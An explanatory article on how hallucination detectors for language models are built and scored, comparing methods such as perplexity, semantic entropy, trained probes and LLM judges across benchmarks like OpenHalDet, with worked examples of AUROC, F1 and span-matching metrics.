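# Comparing hallucination detectors across benchmarks: why no single method dominates and how to read such comparisons

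## What does a hallucination detector do, and how are detectors scored?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of this text is fluent but false, or departs from the document it should be based on. Researchers call such output a hallucination. A hallucination detector takes a piece of output from a language model, called the target model, and returns a score for how likely that output is to be hallucinated. A question-answering service can use the score to withhold an answer or to flag a sentence that someone should check.

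Researchers compare hallucination detectors by running them on the same labelled data. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that no family of detectors was best everywhere. To interpret a result like that, readers need to know what the detectors compute, how each dataset defines a hallucination, and what the reported score measures.

### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

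A statement is factual if it agrees with facts about the world, and faithful if a given source text supports it, whether or not it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Relative to that document, "The 2024 Olympics took place in Paris" is true but unsupported, and "The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars" is supported but false. A detector of unfaithful statements should flag the first statement, and a detector of factual errors should flag the second. If a benchmark labels for faithfulness, a factual-error detector that works correctly will be marked wrong on both.

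The distinction is familiar from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark the hallucinated parts of one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, counting anything the article did not support. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article (one system called Sadiq Khan, then a likely candidate for mayor of London, a former mayor) and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. One summary correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article didn't give that date. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but the pretrained systems, which had been trained on more background text, had the largest share of correct ones. The difference between the two definitions therefore probably matters more for today's models than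 it did for those of 2020.

The opposite case, an answer that is supported by its context but false, rarely arises by accident, and benchmark builders create it deliberately. *FaithEval* (Ming et al., 2024) tests whether a model stays faithful to its context even when that context includes a false claim, such as that the moon is made of marshmallows.

"Hallucination" generally means output that is false or that is not supported by the source it should rely on, but each dataset sets its own version of this definition. Bang and colleagues define it as output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. Under their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. A dataset with current reference answers would label the same response as hallucinated. *Detecting hallucinations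 in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) targets a narrower class, called confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different claim. A popular misconception that the model repeats every time is therefore not a confabulation.

### What a detector can see

Detectors differ in how much access to the target model they need. A black-box detector uses only text. A gray-box detector also uses the probabilities that the target model assigned to its tokens. A white-box detector uses the model's internals, such as its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing text. Li and colleagues use these three levels, but *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) uses only two and counts token-probability methods as white-box. A detector called "white-box" in one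 paper may therefore need far less access than one called "white-box" in another. Access also depends on the vendor. GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but available by the time they published.

### The families of detectors

Token probability is the cheapest signal. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain it with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model can put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a" the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever one the model picks is likely to be wrong. Perplexity condenses this into one number for a response of T tokens:

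$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where p_t is the probability of token t given everything before it. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.8 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25; with 0.5 and 0.125 it is 4, and the detector treats it as more suspect. The method needs gray-box access and a single response. Its weakness is that improbable wording and improbable content look the same. As Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out, the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Averaging over tokens deals with the length but not with the rare words.

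Self-reported confidence needs only the target model's text output. The detector prompts the model with the question and the model's answer to give its confidence, as a number between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct, and uses one minus that number as the score. A related method, called self-evaluation or P(True), poses a true-or-false question about the answer and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". It is a gray-box method because it needs that probability. Both methods depend on the model's confidence tracking its accuracy, which neither procedure guarantees.

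Sampling-based detectors ask the target model the same question several times and measure how much the responses disagree. In SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues generate 20 extra responses with more randomness and compare each sentence of the original response with all of them. They tested five comparison methods. One uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to detect whether one text entails or contradicts another, and averages the probability of contradiction over the samples. Another prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, then averages the answers, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. If 15 of the 20 samples fail to support a sentence, the sentence scores 0.75. SelfCheckGPT needs only black-box access to the target model, but it requires generating 20 extra responses.

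A complication is that samples can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced and Farquhar and colleagues developed, deals with this in three steps. It samples several answers to a question x. It then groups them into clusters, putting two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally it computes the entropy over the clusters:

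$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Here P(c | x) is the share of probability assigned to cluster c. A discrete variant uses the share of sampled answers in the cluster instead, so it needs no token probabilities and works as a black-box method. If ten answers all mean Paris, they form one cluster with share 1, and the entropy is 0. If eight of ten answers name one drug target and two name another, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. An even split gives ln 2, or 0.69.

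The method can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently, because ten copies of the same wrong answer have an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is why they speak of confabulations. The clustering can also overstate uncertainty. In one of their examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" even though there was little uncertainty between them.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the target model's activations. For SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34 in place of 1. They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the activations of one layer, and trained a network with three hidden layers to tell true from false. They always tested it on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%,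 depending on the language model, compared with about 50% for guessing. Besides white-box access, a probe needs labelled examples, which a detector's access level does not indicate.

Grounding checkers don't use the target model. They take a source text and a response, usually with the question, and estimate whether the source supports the response. *Luna* (2024) describes one built by fine-tuning an NLI model. It estimates the probability that the retrieved documents support each token of the response, and marks stretches with low probability as hallucinated. The method is black-box and needs no extra samples, but it requires a source, and it would not flag the Olympics on Mars example.

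An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict. In a typical prompt from *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), the judge receives a question, a context and an answer, and must return FAIL if the answer contradicts the context or adds information to it, and PASS otherwise. In a second version, the judge must also give its reasoning. An LLM judge also needs only text. With other instructions, it can check an answer against reference answers or its own stored knowledge, which measures factuality.

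### The parts of a benchmark

A detector benchmark consists of a dataset with its labels, splits, test procedure and metric. Li and colleagues describe these more fully than most. They take prompts from existing datasets for question answering, summarization, mathematics, code and other tasks. Four open-weight target models, two Llama and two Qwen, answer the prompts. Each model produces one main response for the detectors to judge and five random ones for the sampling-based methods. All detectors see the same responses.

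In many other benchmarks, the target model did not write the responses. Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural errors, which a model makes while doing a task normally, from semi-natural errors, which researchers provoke (for example, by withholding a passage needed to answer the question), and synthetic errors, which researchers insert themselves or ask a model to write. The widely used HaluEval dataset contains 35,000 hallucinated samples that ChatGPT wrote on request. Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that such text carries traces of the instruction to be wrong, and instead built 212 question-and-answer pairs with answers that a human non-expert gave from memory.

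Which detectors can run properly also depends on who or what wrote the text. Perplexity relies on the probabilities of the model that wrote it. If ChatGPT or a person wrote the text, the researcher has to compute the probabilities with another model, which gives a different signal, though it is still called perplexity. Manakul and colleagues tried this with LLaMA in place of GPT-3, and the results were noticeably worse.

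The labels used to score detectors can come from people or from a language model. Manakul and colleagues had people grade 1,908 sentences from GPT-3's biographical passages as accurate, partly inaccurate or entirely wrong. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, giving it the acceptable answers and, where available, known wrong ones. An LLM judge can therefore be one of the detectors being compared, the source of the labels, or both. A label may apply to a whole response, a sentence, a single claim or a span of words. Verdicts on spans can be combined into a verdict on the response, for example by taking the worst span, but a verdict on the response doesn't show which spans are wrong.

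The split determines which data a detector is trained on before it is tested. Li and colleagues use 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same proportion of hallucinations in each part. A probe trained this way is tested on new examples from a dataset it was trained on. Perplexity is not trained on the dataset at all, and SAPLMA was originally tested on topics left out of its training data.

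### AUROC and the metrics that need a threshold

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Take three hallucinated answers with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four correct answers with scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answer with 0.9 outscores all four correct ones, the one with 0.7 outscores three, and the one with 0.4 outscores two. That makes 9 pairs of 12 in the right order, and an AUROC of 0.75. A tie counts as half a pair. (With seven answers the figure would be very uncertain.)

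AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all seven would leave it at 0.75, so one table can compare detectors that output perplexities, entropies or probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which means the wrong answer got the higher entropy in roughly 79 of 100 such pairs.

A service that must decide whether to show an answer needs more than an order. It needs a threshold, a score at which it starts to flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: hallucinated items flagged, and correct items left alone. All four need a threshold, and for the seven answers above they move with it:

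| Flag scores of at least | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row.

Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of items that are hallucinated. Of the sentences that Manakul and colleagues collected, 73% contained an error. A detector that flags every sentence in that dataset has a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. Manakul and colleagues report AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, instead of AUROC. AUC-PR needs no threshold, but its value for random guessing is the base rate. On their data, GPT-3's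 token probabilities scored 83.2 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for guessing. A reader used to AUROC, where guessing scores 50, could overestimate this result.

A judge that answers only PASS or FAIL has a built-in threshold. Its scores take only two values, so most pairs may be ties, and its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Applying a threshold of 0.60 to the example's scores and keeping only the verdicts would lower the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.71. A judge that gives only verdicts can therefore rank below a detector with graded scores in an AUROC table, even if both would flag exactly the same answers at the threshold in use.

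### Comparing detectors and ranking language models

"Hallucination benchmark" can also refer to a test that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate, such as HalluLens or FaithEval. Ming and colleagues report in *FaithEval* that larger models are not necessarily more faithful to their context, but this finding does not show whether any detector could have caught the errors. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evaluations of hallucinations in models' summaries from evaluations of the detectors that look for them, and criticizes both for covering too few recent models.

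Model rankings compare hallucination rates, such as 10% of answers for one model and 30% for another. In a comparison of detectors, these are only the base rates, and either model's errors may be easier to detect. The two kinds of test can also treat refusals differently. A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, so Bang and colleagues want the metric to count refusals. Li and colleagues remove abstentions before scoring detectors, so the AUROC doesn't include them.

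## Do large comparisons find a best detector?

A detector dominates a comparison if it is the best, or tied for the best, in every setting. A setting is usually one dataset or task combined with one target model. Being best on average is weaker. Suppose detector A scores 85, 85 and 55 on three datasets and detector B scores 70 on all three. A has the higher average, 75 against 70, but it does not dominate B, and B is the better choice for data that resemble the third dataset. So "no method dominates" can be true whether one detector clearly leads on average or all of them perform about equally well.

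### What OpenHalDet found

Most detectors were first tested on different models and data. EigenScore, for instance, was first tested on three question-answering datasets with older OPT and LLaMA models. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on the same responses and labels. The 17 datasets cover eight scenarios. Eight datasets are question answering, two are mathematics and two are code. The other five scenarios have one dataset each: answers based on retrieved documents (RAGTruth), summarization, science problems that require a theorem, tool use (choosing a software tool and writing the call to it) and multilingual reading comprehension. With four target models, that makes 32 combinations of scenario and model.

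Six of the detectors are familiar: perplexity, self-reported confidence, self-evaluation, SelfCheckGPT (in two versions), semantic entropy and SAPLMA. Four more use samples. Lexical similarity compares their wording, LN-Entropy measures how improbable they are under the target model, and SAR does the same but weights the samples by how well they agree in meaning. EigenScore measures how widely the samples' activations spread. The last six (CCS, HaloScope, MIND, SEP, ICR Probe and PRISM) fit a small model to activations or to features computed from them.

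Li and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100, so guessing scores 50. The table gives the leading detector and its score for each combination. A dagger marks detectors not trained on labelled answers.

| Scenario | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM 82.0 | MIND 78.4 | SAPLMA 80.9 | MIND 78.3 |
| Retrieved documents | PRISM 80.2 | SAPLMA 70.3 | MIND 79.2 | MIND 83.7 |
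| Summarization | PRISM 67.7 | SelfCheckGPT-NLI† 70.0 | MIND 67.4 | PRISM 66.5 |
| Mathematics | MIND 84.1 | MIND 79.0 | Self-evaluation† 77.3 | LN-Entropy† 82.5 |
| Science | PRISM 80.5 | MIND 81.0 | MIND 79.4 | MIND 80.6 |
| Code | EigenScore† 72.1 | Self-evaluation† 77.4 | Self-evaluation† 64.5 | SEP 69.4 |
| Tool use | SAPLMA 93.2 | MIND 88.0 | SAPLMA 89.8 | SAPLMA 88.0 |
| Multilingual | SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore† 73.8 | SAR† 80.3 | MIND 72.1 | MIND 75.2 |

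On Llama-3.1-8B alone, five detectors lead at least one of the eight scenarios. PRISM leads four, and MIND, EigenScore, SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore lead one each. Across all four models, ten detectors lead at least one scenario, counting SelfCheckGPT's two versions separately.

Changing the target model can matter as much as changing the task. On RAGTruth, PRISM ranks first with Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC 80.2), fourth with Llama-3.2-3B (62.0), and ninth out of 17 with Qwen3-8B (60.3). The prompts are the same, but each model writes its own answers and has its own activations, so both the errors and the evidence available to the detector differ.

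Grouping the detectors by their access to the model doesn't produce a winner either. On Llama-3.2-3B, gray-box detectors average 66.5, black-box detectors 66.1 and white-box detectors 65.9. White-box detectors have the highest average on the other three models, but they lead gray-box detectors by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that more access raises the best achievable score but doesn't guarantee a good one. The group averages are a poor summary, though, because they combine very different detectors. On Llama-3.2-3B, the white-box detectors MIND and CCS average 75.5 and 56.7, respectively.

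### Probes trained on labels lead most of the table

Grouping the detectors by training instead of access shows a clearer pattern. In OpenHalDet, five detectors learn from answers labelled as correct or hallucinated: SAPLMA, MIND, SEP, PRISM and ICR Probe. (An overview table in the paper lists MIND as unsupervised and SEP as trained on semantic entropy, but according to the implementation notes, Li and colleagues trained both on the hallucination labels.) These five lead 24 of the 32 combinations, compared with the roughly nine expected if the leads were spread at random among the 17 detector versions.

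Trained detectors lead all 16 combinations in question answering, retrieved documents, science and tool use. In tool use, the best trained detector is 8 to 18 points ahead of the best untrained one. Code is the main exception, with untrained detectors leading on three of the four models. In a smaller experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a trained probe came first on all seven datasets, though twice by less than a point. *FLaG* (2026), which proposes a trained detector, reports a similar pattern. In its tests, untrained methods such as semantic entropy and EigenScore did well on particular datasets but not on average, and supervised probes raised the average substantially.

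It is therefore correct that no family dominates, but SAPLMA or MIND has the best average on each of the four main models, 4 to 6 points above the best untrained detector. Dominance is also a very strict test for a table of this size. Suppose one detector is truly the best everywhere, but random variation in the test data puts another detector first 5% of the time. If the 32 results were independent, the best detector would come first in all of them with probability 0.95³², or 19%. Over the 68 combinations of dataset and model, the probability would be 3%. In a large enough comparison, even a detector that is truly the best everywhere will almost never come first in every result.

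Even when no detector is best everywhere, one detector can still do worse than another in every setting. SAPLMA scores higher than self-reported confidence in all 32 combinations. But this result doesn't always hold when the settings are divided into individual datasets. On HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, self-reported confidence beats SAPLMA by 70.0 to 56.1 with Qwen3-14B.

Training on labels does not guarantee a good detector. ICR Probe learns from labels and averages only 59 to 61. SEP averages 77.8 on Llama-3.1-8B but 62.2 on Qwen3-8B. MIND leads 13 combinations and is about 3 points behind the best detector on average, but on code with Qwen3-14B it scores 54.0, which is close to guessing and 15 points behind the best.

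### Is it fair to compare trained and untrained detectors?

The trained probes have an advantage that isn't apparent from their scores, because their training and test answers come from the same dataset and the same judge labelled both. A probe can therefore learn what gets labelled a hallucination in this dataset, and perhaps also the judge's habits. The TriviaQA test set has 1,964 answers, which implies a training set three times as large. Few users could assemble nearly 5,900 labelled answers for their own application.

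Li and colleagues used the test set to choose whether high or low scores from each detector indicate hallucination. A detector that ranked the answers slightly backwards, with an AUROC of 45, would therefore appear in the table with 55. This slightly helps untrained detectors, as it does weak detectors of every kind, and it can't explain why the trained ones lead.

Much of MIND's success in OpenHalDet seems to come from the labels. MIND was originally unsupervised, and *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) tested it that way, along with CCS, on statements from three datasets. Both mostly did worse than asking the model whether the statement was true. The comparison is loose because the data and metric differ from OpenHalDet's.

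The order may plausibly reverse when few labels are available, but the evidence for this is weak. Li and colleagues ran a separate efficiency test on Llama-3.2-3B with at most 100 examples from each of four datasets. SAR averaged 84.8 and SAPLMA 58.3, whereas in the full evaluation on the same datasets SAR averages 70.4 and SAPLMA 72.5. The lack of training data could explain SAPLMA's lower score, but SAR needs no training and its score still rose by 14 points, most likely because each test set held only about 20 answers.

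The more serious doubt is whether a trained probe keeps its lead on data unlike its training set. Several studies found that it often does not:

- *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) moved detectors between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Simple linear probes and more elaborate detectors both fell to nearly random performance. Even within a dataset, no detector won consistently, and the elaborate ones had no clear advantage over the linear probes.
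- *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, using the activations of a separate model that reads the text, and tested them on HaluEval. AUROC was 84 to 94 for question answering, 68 to 80 for dialogue and 64 to 70 for summarization. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the second result. It does contain summaries, however, and the probes still lost 10 to 17 points on them.
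- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examined detectors that rely on individual neurons and found that some did worse than chance in a new subject area. It recommends new labels and new training for each area.

More encouragingly, *FLaG* reports that its detector loses little performance when moved between datasets, even between two with different answer formats and languages. Because the same paper introduces the detector, an independent comparison would be useful.

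How well a detector transfers between models probably depends on whether the activations or only the text come from a different model. *CHORD* (2026) trained SAPLMA, SEP and a third detector on one of three 8-billion-parameter models and applied them to the other two, where their accuracy dropped to almost random. The same direction can have a different meaning in another model's activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes lost only 2 to 4 points on text that another model had written, but these probes still used the activations of the model they were built for.

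Whether OpenHalDet's comparison is fair depends on what the reader has to work with. It is a reasonable guide for someone with access to the target model's activations and many labelled answers from the intended application. For someone without labels, only the comparison among untrained detectors is useful, and the best detector is less clear there because it changes with the model. The highest average belongs to perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B (73.2), SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore on Llama-3.2-3B (69.3) and self-evaluation on the two Qwen models (71.8 and 70.6).

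### The best average depends on the averaging

Even the ranking of SAPLMA and MIND can depend on how the scores are averaged. On Qwen3-8B, SAPLMA has the higher average over the 17 datasets, 75.7 against 74.2, but MIND has the higher average over the eight scenarios, 74.7 against 73.1. Question answering accounts for eight of the 17 datasets, so it gets almost half the weight in the first average and one eighth in the second. SAPLMA's lead in the first average depends on a single dataset, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. SAPLMA scores 95.3 on it and MIND 57.8, and without it MIND would have the higher average either way.

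*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) is a more extreme case. It compares six detectors on four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. This design is too weak to settle which detector is best. On the ARC-Challenge dataset, only five of the 200 answers were hallucinated. In 18 of the 72 combinations of detector, model and dataset, all the answers had the same label, so AUROC is undefined. Cherif also reversed the scores of three detectors after finding that they tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones.

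The study is useful because it reports two averages with different winners. When AUROC is calculated once over all 600 answers, self-evaluation scores 68.8 and self-consistency, a sampling-based detector, scores 63.8. When AUROC is calculated separately for each model and dataset and then averaged, self-consistency wins by 68.6 to 62.7. Self-consistency is also ahead on two of the three individual datasets.

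The pooled figure can support the opposite conclusion because the datasets have very different base rates. About 93% of the answers to TruthfulQA were hallucinated, compared with 74% for Natural Questions and 2.5% for ARC-Challenge. That gives roughly 339 hallucinated and 261 correct answers, which form about 88,500 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. Only 13% of these pairs come from a single dataset. In the other 87%, a detector can raise its AUROC just by scoring TruthfulQA answers higher than ARC-Challenge answers, even if it can't tell hallucinated answers from correct ones within either dataset. A pooled AUROC therefore partly measures whether a detector recognizes the difficult dataset.

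### Checkers and judges that read only the text

OpenHalDet includes no grounding checkers and no LLM judge other than the target model itself, so we can't tell from it whether one of those would have done best. Researchers have compared such methods for longer, mainly on summaries. They needed these methods because the usual measures of summary quality were bad at catching hallucinations. ROUGE, for example, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites a finding that 25% of summaries from leading systems of the time contained hallucinated content, although the systems scored well on such measures.

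Two earlier comparisons reached similar conclusions. TRUE (Honovich et al., 2022) scored checkers by AUROC on individual examples from 11 datasets. Large NLI models did well, and so did methods that generate questions from a text and compare the answers with the source. The two approaches had complementary strengths. AggreFact (Tang et al., 2023) combined nine sets of labelled summaries and grouped them by the kind of system that wrote them. No checker was best for every kind of system or error, and much of the then-recent progress was on summaries from outdated systems.

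*SHAM-Bench* (2026) extends these comparisons to more text-generation tasks and smaller units of text. Of the seven detectors it evaluates, MiniCheck and AlignScore judge whole sentences, and others mark individual tokens or prompt a language model to extract the hallucinated spans.

The broadest test of text-only methods on the older pattern is by Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They examined six types of metric: word overlap, similarity of meaning, a general-purpose text evaluator called UniEval, the question-based checker Q², an NLI classifier called Critic that had been fitted to dialogue data, and GPT-4 as a judge. They also built an ensemble from five of the scores. To see how well the metrics agreed with people, they used existing responses with human labels, in three dialogue subsets of a benchmark called Begin and two subsets of HaluEval:

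| Data | GPT-4 judge | Ensemble | Q² | Critic | Similarity to source | UniEval consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Begin, TC | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Begin, WoW | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
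| Average | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The judge has the best average, and Kulkarni and colleagues call it the most reliable method. However, it leads on only two of the five subsets and comes fourth on the HaluEval questions. Its narrow lead over the ensemble is also weak evidence that it is better, because the two were scored with different metrics. The judge and Critic give only verdicts, so their figures are F1 scores (averaged over both classes and weighted by class size), while the others are areas under the precision-recall curve. The table does support the claim that the judge avoids very bad results. Its lowest score is 0.66, while every other method scores 0.56 or below on at least one subset. The "GPT-4" judge was the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models could do as judges.

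The word "mirage" in the paper's subtitle refers to another problem. On the first two Begin subsets, the UniEval consistency score and the similarity score were right about largely the same responses as the better metrics. Kulkarni and colleagues found that both had labelled every response as hallucinated, which was correct for most responses in those subsets.

The 37 language models mentioned in the study's abstract wrote new answers for two other datasets, TruthfulQA and FaithDial. These answers have no human labels, so they cannot be used to check the judge's accuracy. They do show how the metrics' scores change with a model's size and training, and how often the metrics disagree. For example, Gemma models often declined to answer, and these responses got poor scores on the similarity metric but good scores from Critic and the GPT-4 judge.

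## Why does a detector do well on one dataset and badly on another?

A detector's score on a dataset depends on which errors the dataset contains and which of them the detector can catch. Semantic entropy, for example, can do well on a dataset full of wild guesses and fail on one full of popular myths.

### Every dataset is a different task

Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of a detector d and a benchmark B together:

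$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right],\qquad \hat{\ell}=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

Each item in the benchmark has an input x, an output y, the available evidence E (such as a source document) and a label ℓ, which may itself be wrong. The detector processes x, y and E. The function Π converts the result into the same form as the labels, for instance by applying a threshold or by taking the highest token score as the score for the whole response. The metric μ compares the converted result with the label, and S is the average over the benchmark's distribution of items, D. When the dataset changes, everything with a subscript B can change while d stays the same. (AUROC compares pairs of items, so it doesn't fit the formula exactly, but it depends on the same ingredients.)

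Belikova and Rykov describe benchmarks along three axes. One is provenance, which is whether the errors are natural, provoked or synthetic. Provenance determines what kinds of errors a benchmark contains and how common they are. Natural errors depend heavily on the target model. In RAGTruth, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contain unsupported content, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. Provoked errors over-represent the kinds of failure that the researchers' method triggers. HaluEval-Wild, for instance, consists of real user queries chosen because they were likely to make models fail.

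A dataset's typology is the set of hallucination types that its labels distinguish. HaluEval uses one label for all hallucinations. RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions and marks each as evident or subtle, so a researcher can check whether a detector finds only the evident ones. FaithBench also has labels for benign and questionable hallucinations. Anyone who converts these labels to yes or no has to decide whether benign cases count as hallucinations, and the detectors' scores will depend on that decision.

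Granularity is the size of the unit that gets a label: a response, a claim or a span of words. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won three Nobel Prizes." She won two, so the whole sentence is labeled hallucinated at the response level, but only "three" is at the span level. At the claim level, the result depends on how the sentence is split. If birthplace, birth year and prizes are separate claims, one claim in three is false. If birthplace and birth year form one claim, one in two is false. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat the splitting as part of the detection method.

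The table places six datasets on these axes, based on the accounts of Belikova and Rykov, Marín, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*.

| Dataset | Provenance | What the labels distinguish | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Natural: six models answer questions, summarize texts and describe structured data | Conflict or baseless addition, each evident or subtle | Span |
| HaluEval | Synthetic: ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on request | Hallucinated or not | Response |
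| TruthfulQA | Reference answers, right and wrong, to 817 questions that invite misconceptions | Correct or incorrect | Response |
| HaluBench | Accounts differ | Pass or fail | Response |
| FaithBench | Natural: summaries by recent models | Questionable, benign or unwanted; unwanted ones are intrinsic or extrinsic | Span |
| FActScore | Natural: model outputs split into small factual claims | Supported or unsupported | Claim |

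The source of a dataset's errors can also depend on how researchers use it. No model produced the errors in TruthfulQA's reference answers, but researchers can get natural errors by having a target model answer the questions, as Cherif did. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also warn that researchers often use some datasets, including HaluEval, with both the right and wrong answers in the prompt, which can inflate scores.

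Accounts of how HaluBench was made conflict. Marín groups it with HaluEval as a dataset for which a language model wrote the false answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its answers as freely generated and then graded by an automated judge. If Marín is right, a high score on HaluBench may partly reflect traces left by the instruction to write false answers, and it is weaker evidence that a detector can catch the errors models make in normal use.

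### The same spans can score 0.07 or 0.75

Even for a fixed unit, the score depends on what counts as a match. Suppose a response gives a false date for the opening of a bridge, and an annotator marks "March 1889" but a detector marks only "1889". Exact-span F1 is 0 because the boundaries aren't identical. Character F1, which counts shared characters, is 0.57 because the detector marked 4 of the 10 characters and no others.

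Belikova and Rykov propose a metric called Span Coverage F1. It combines the share of predicted spans that lie inside a reference span with the share of reference spans that contain a predicted one. Both shares are 1 in the example, so the detector gets a perfect score. If the detector had marked "March 1889" and the annotator only "1889", the score would be 0.

To compare the metrics, Belikova and Rykov used 154 English examples, with 1,665 sets of spans in all, from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps the spans of several annotators for each output. In place of a detector's output, they used each annotator's spans in turn as the prediction and built two references from the other annotators' spans. One reference contained the characters that a majority of the others had marked, and the other, the union, contained every character that at least one of them had marked.

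| Metric | Majority as reference | Union as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The predictions are the same in both columns. Span Coverage F1 increases almost by definition, because a wider reference contains more of the predicted spans, so the increase is not evidence that the new metric is better than the old ones. Belikova and Rykov also show that the metric is easy to exploit. Predicting one character inside each reference span covers 3.1% of the marked characters but gets a perfect score of 1.000, so they recommend reporting a measure of overlap alongside Span Coverage F1.

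A human annotator typically scores 0.288 against the majority of the other annotators. A detector with a low exact-span F1 on similar data might therefore be finding errors about as precisely as a person would.

### Sampling finds errors that vary

Sampling-based detectors look for disagreement, so they find errors that change from one sample to the next. Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each and the user sees the most common answer:

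| Question | Ten samples, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 9, Canberra 1 | 0.33 | Wrong |
| Capital of Canada | Ottawa 7, Toronto 3 | 0.61 | Right |
| Birth year of an obscure painter | Six different years: 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 | Wrong |

For the Australian question, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33. The scattered guess about the painter correctly gets by far the highest score. But the myth about Sydney, which the model repeats consistently, gets a lower score than the correct answer about Ottawa. The wrong answer scores higher than the right one in only one of the two pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5.

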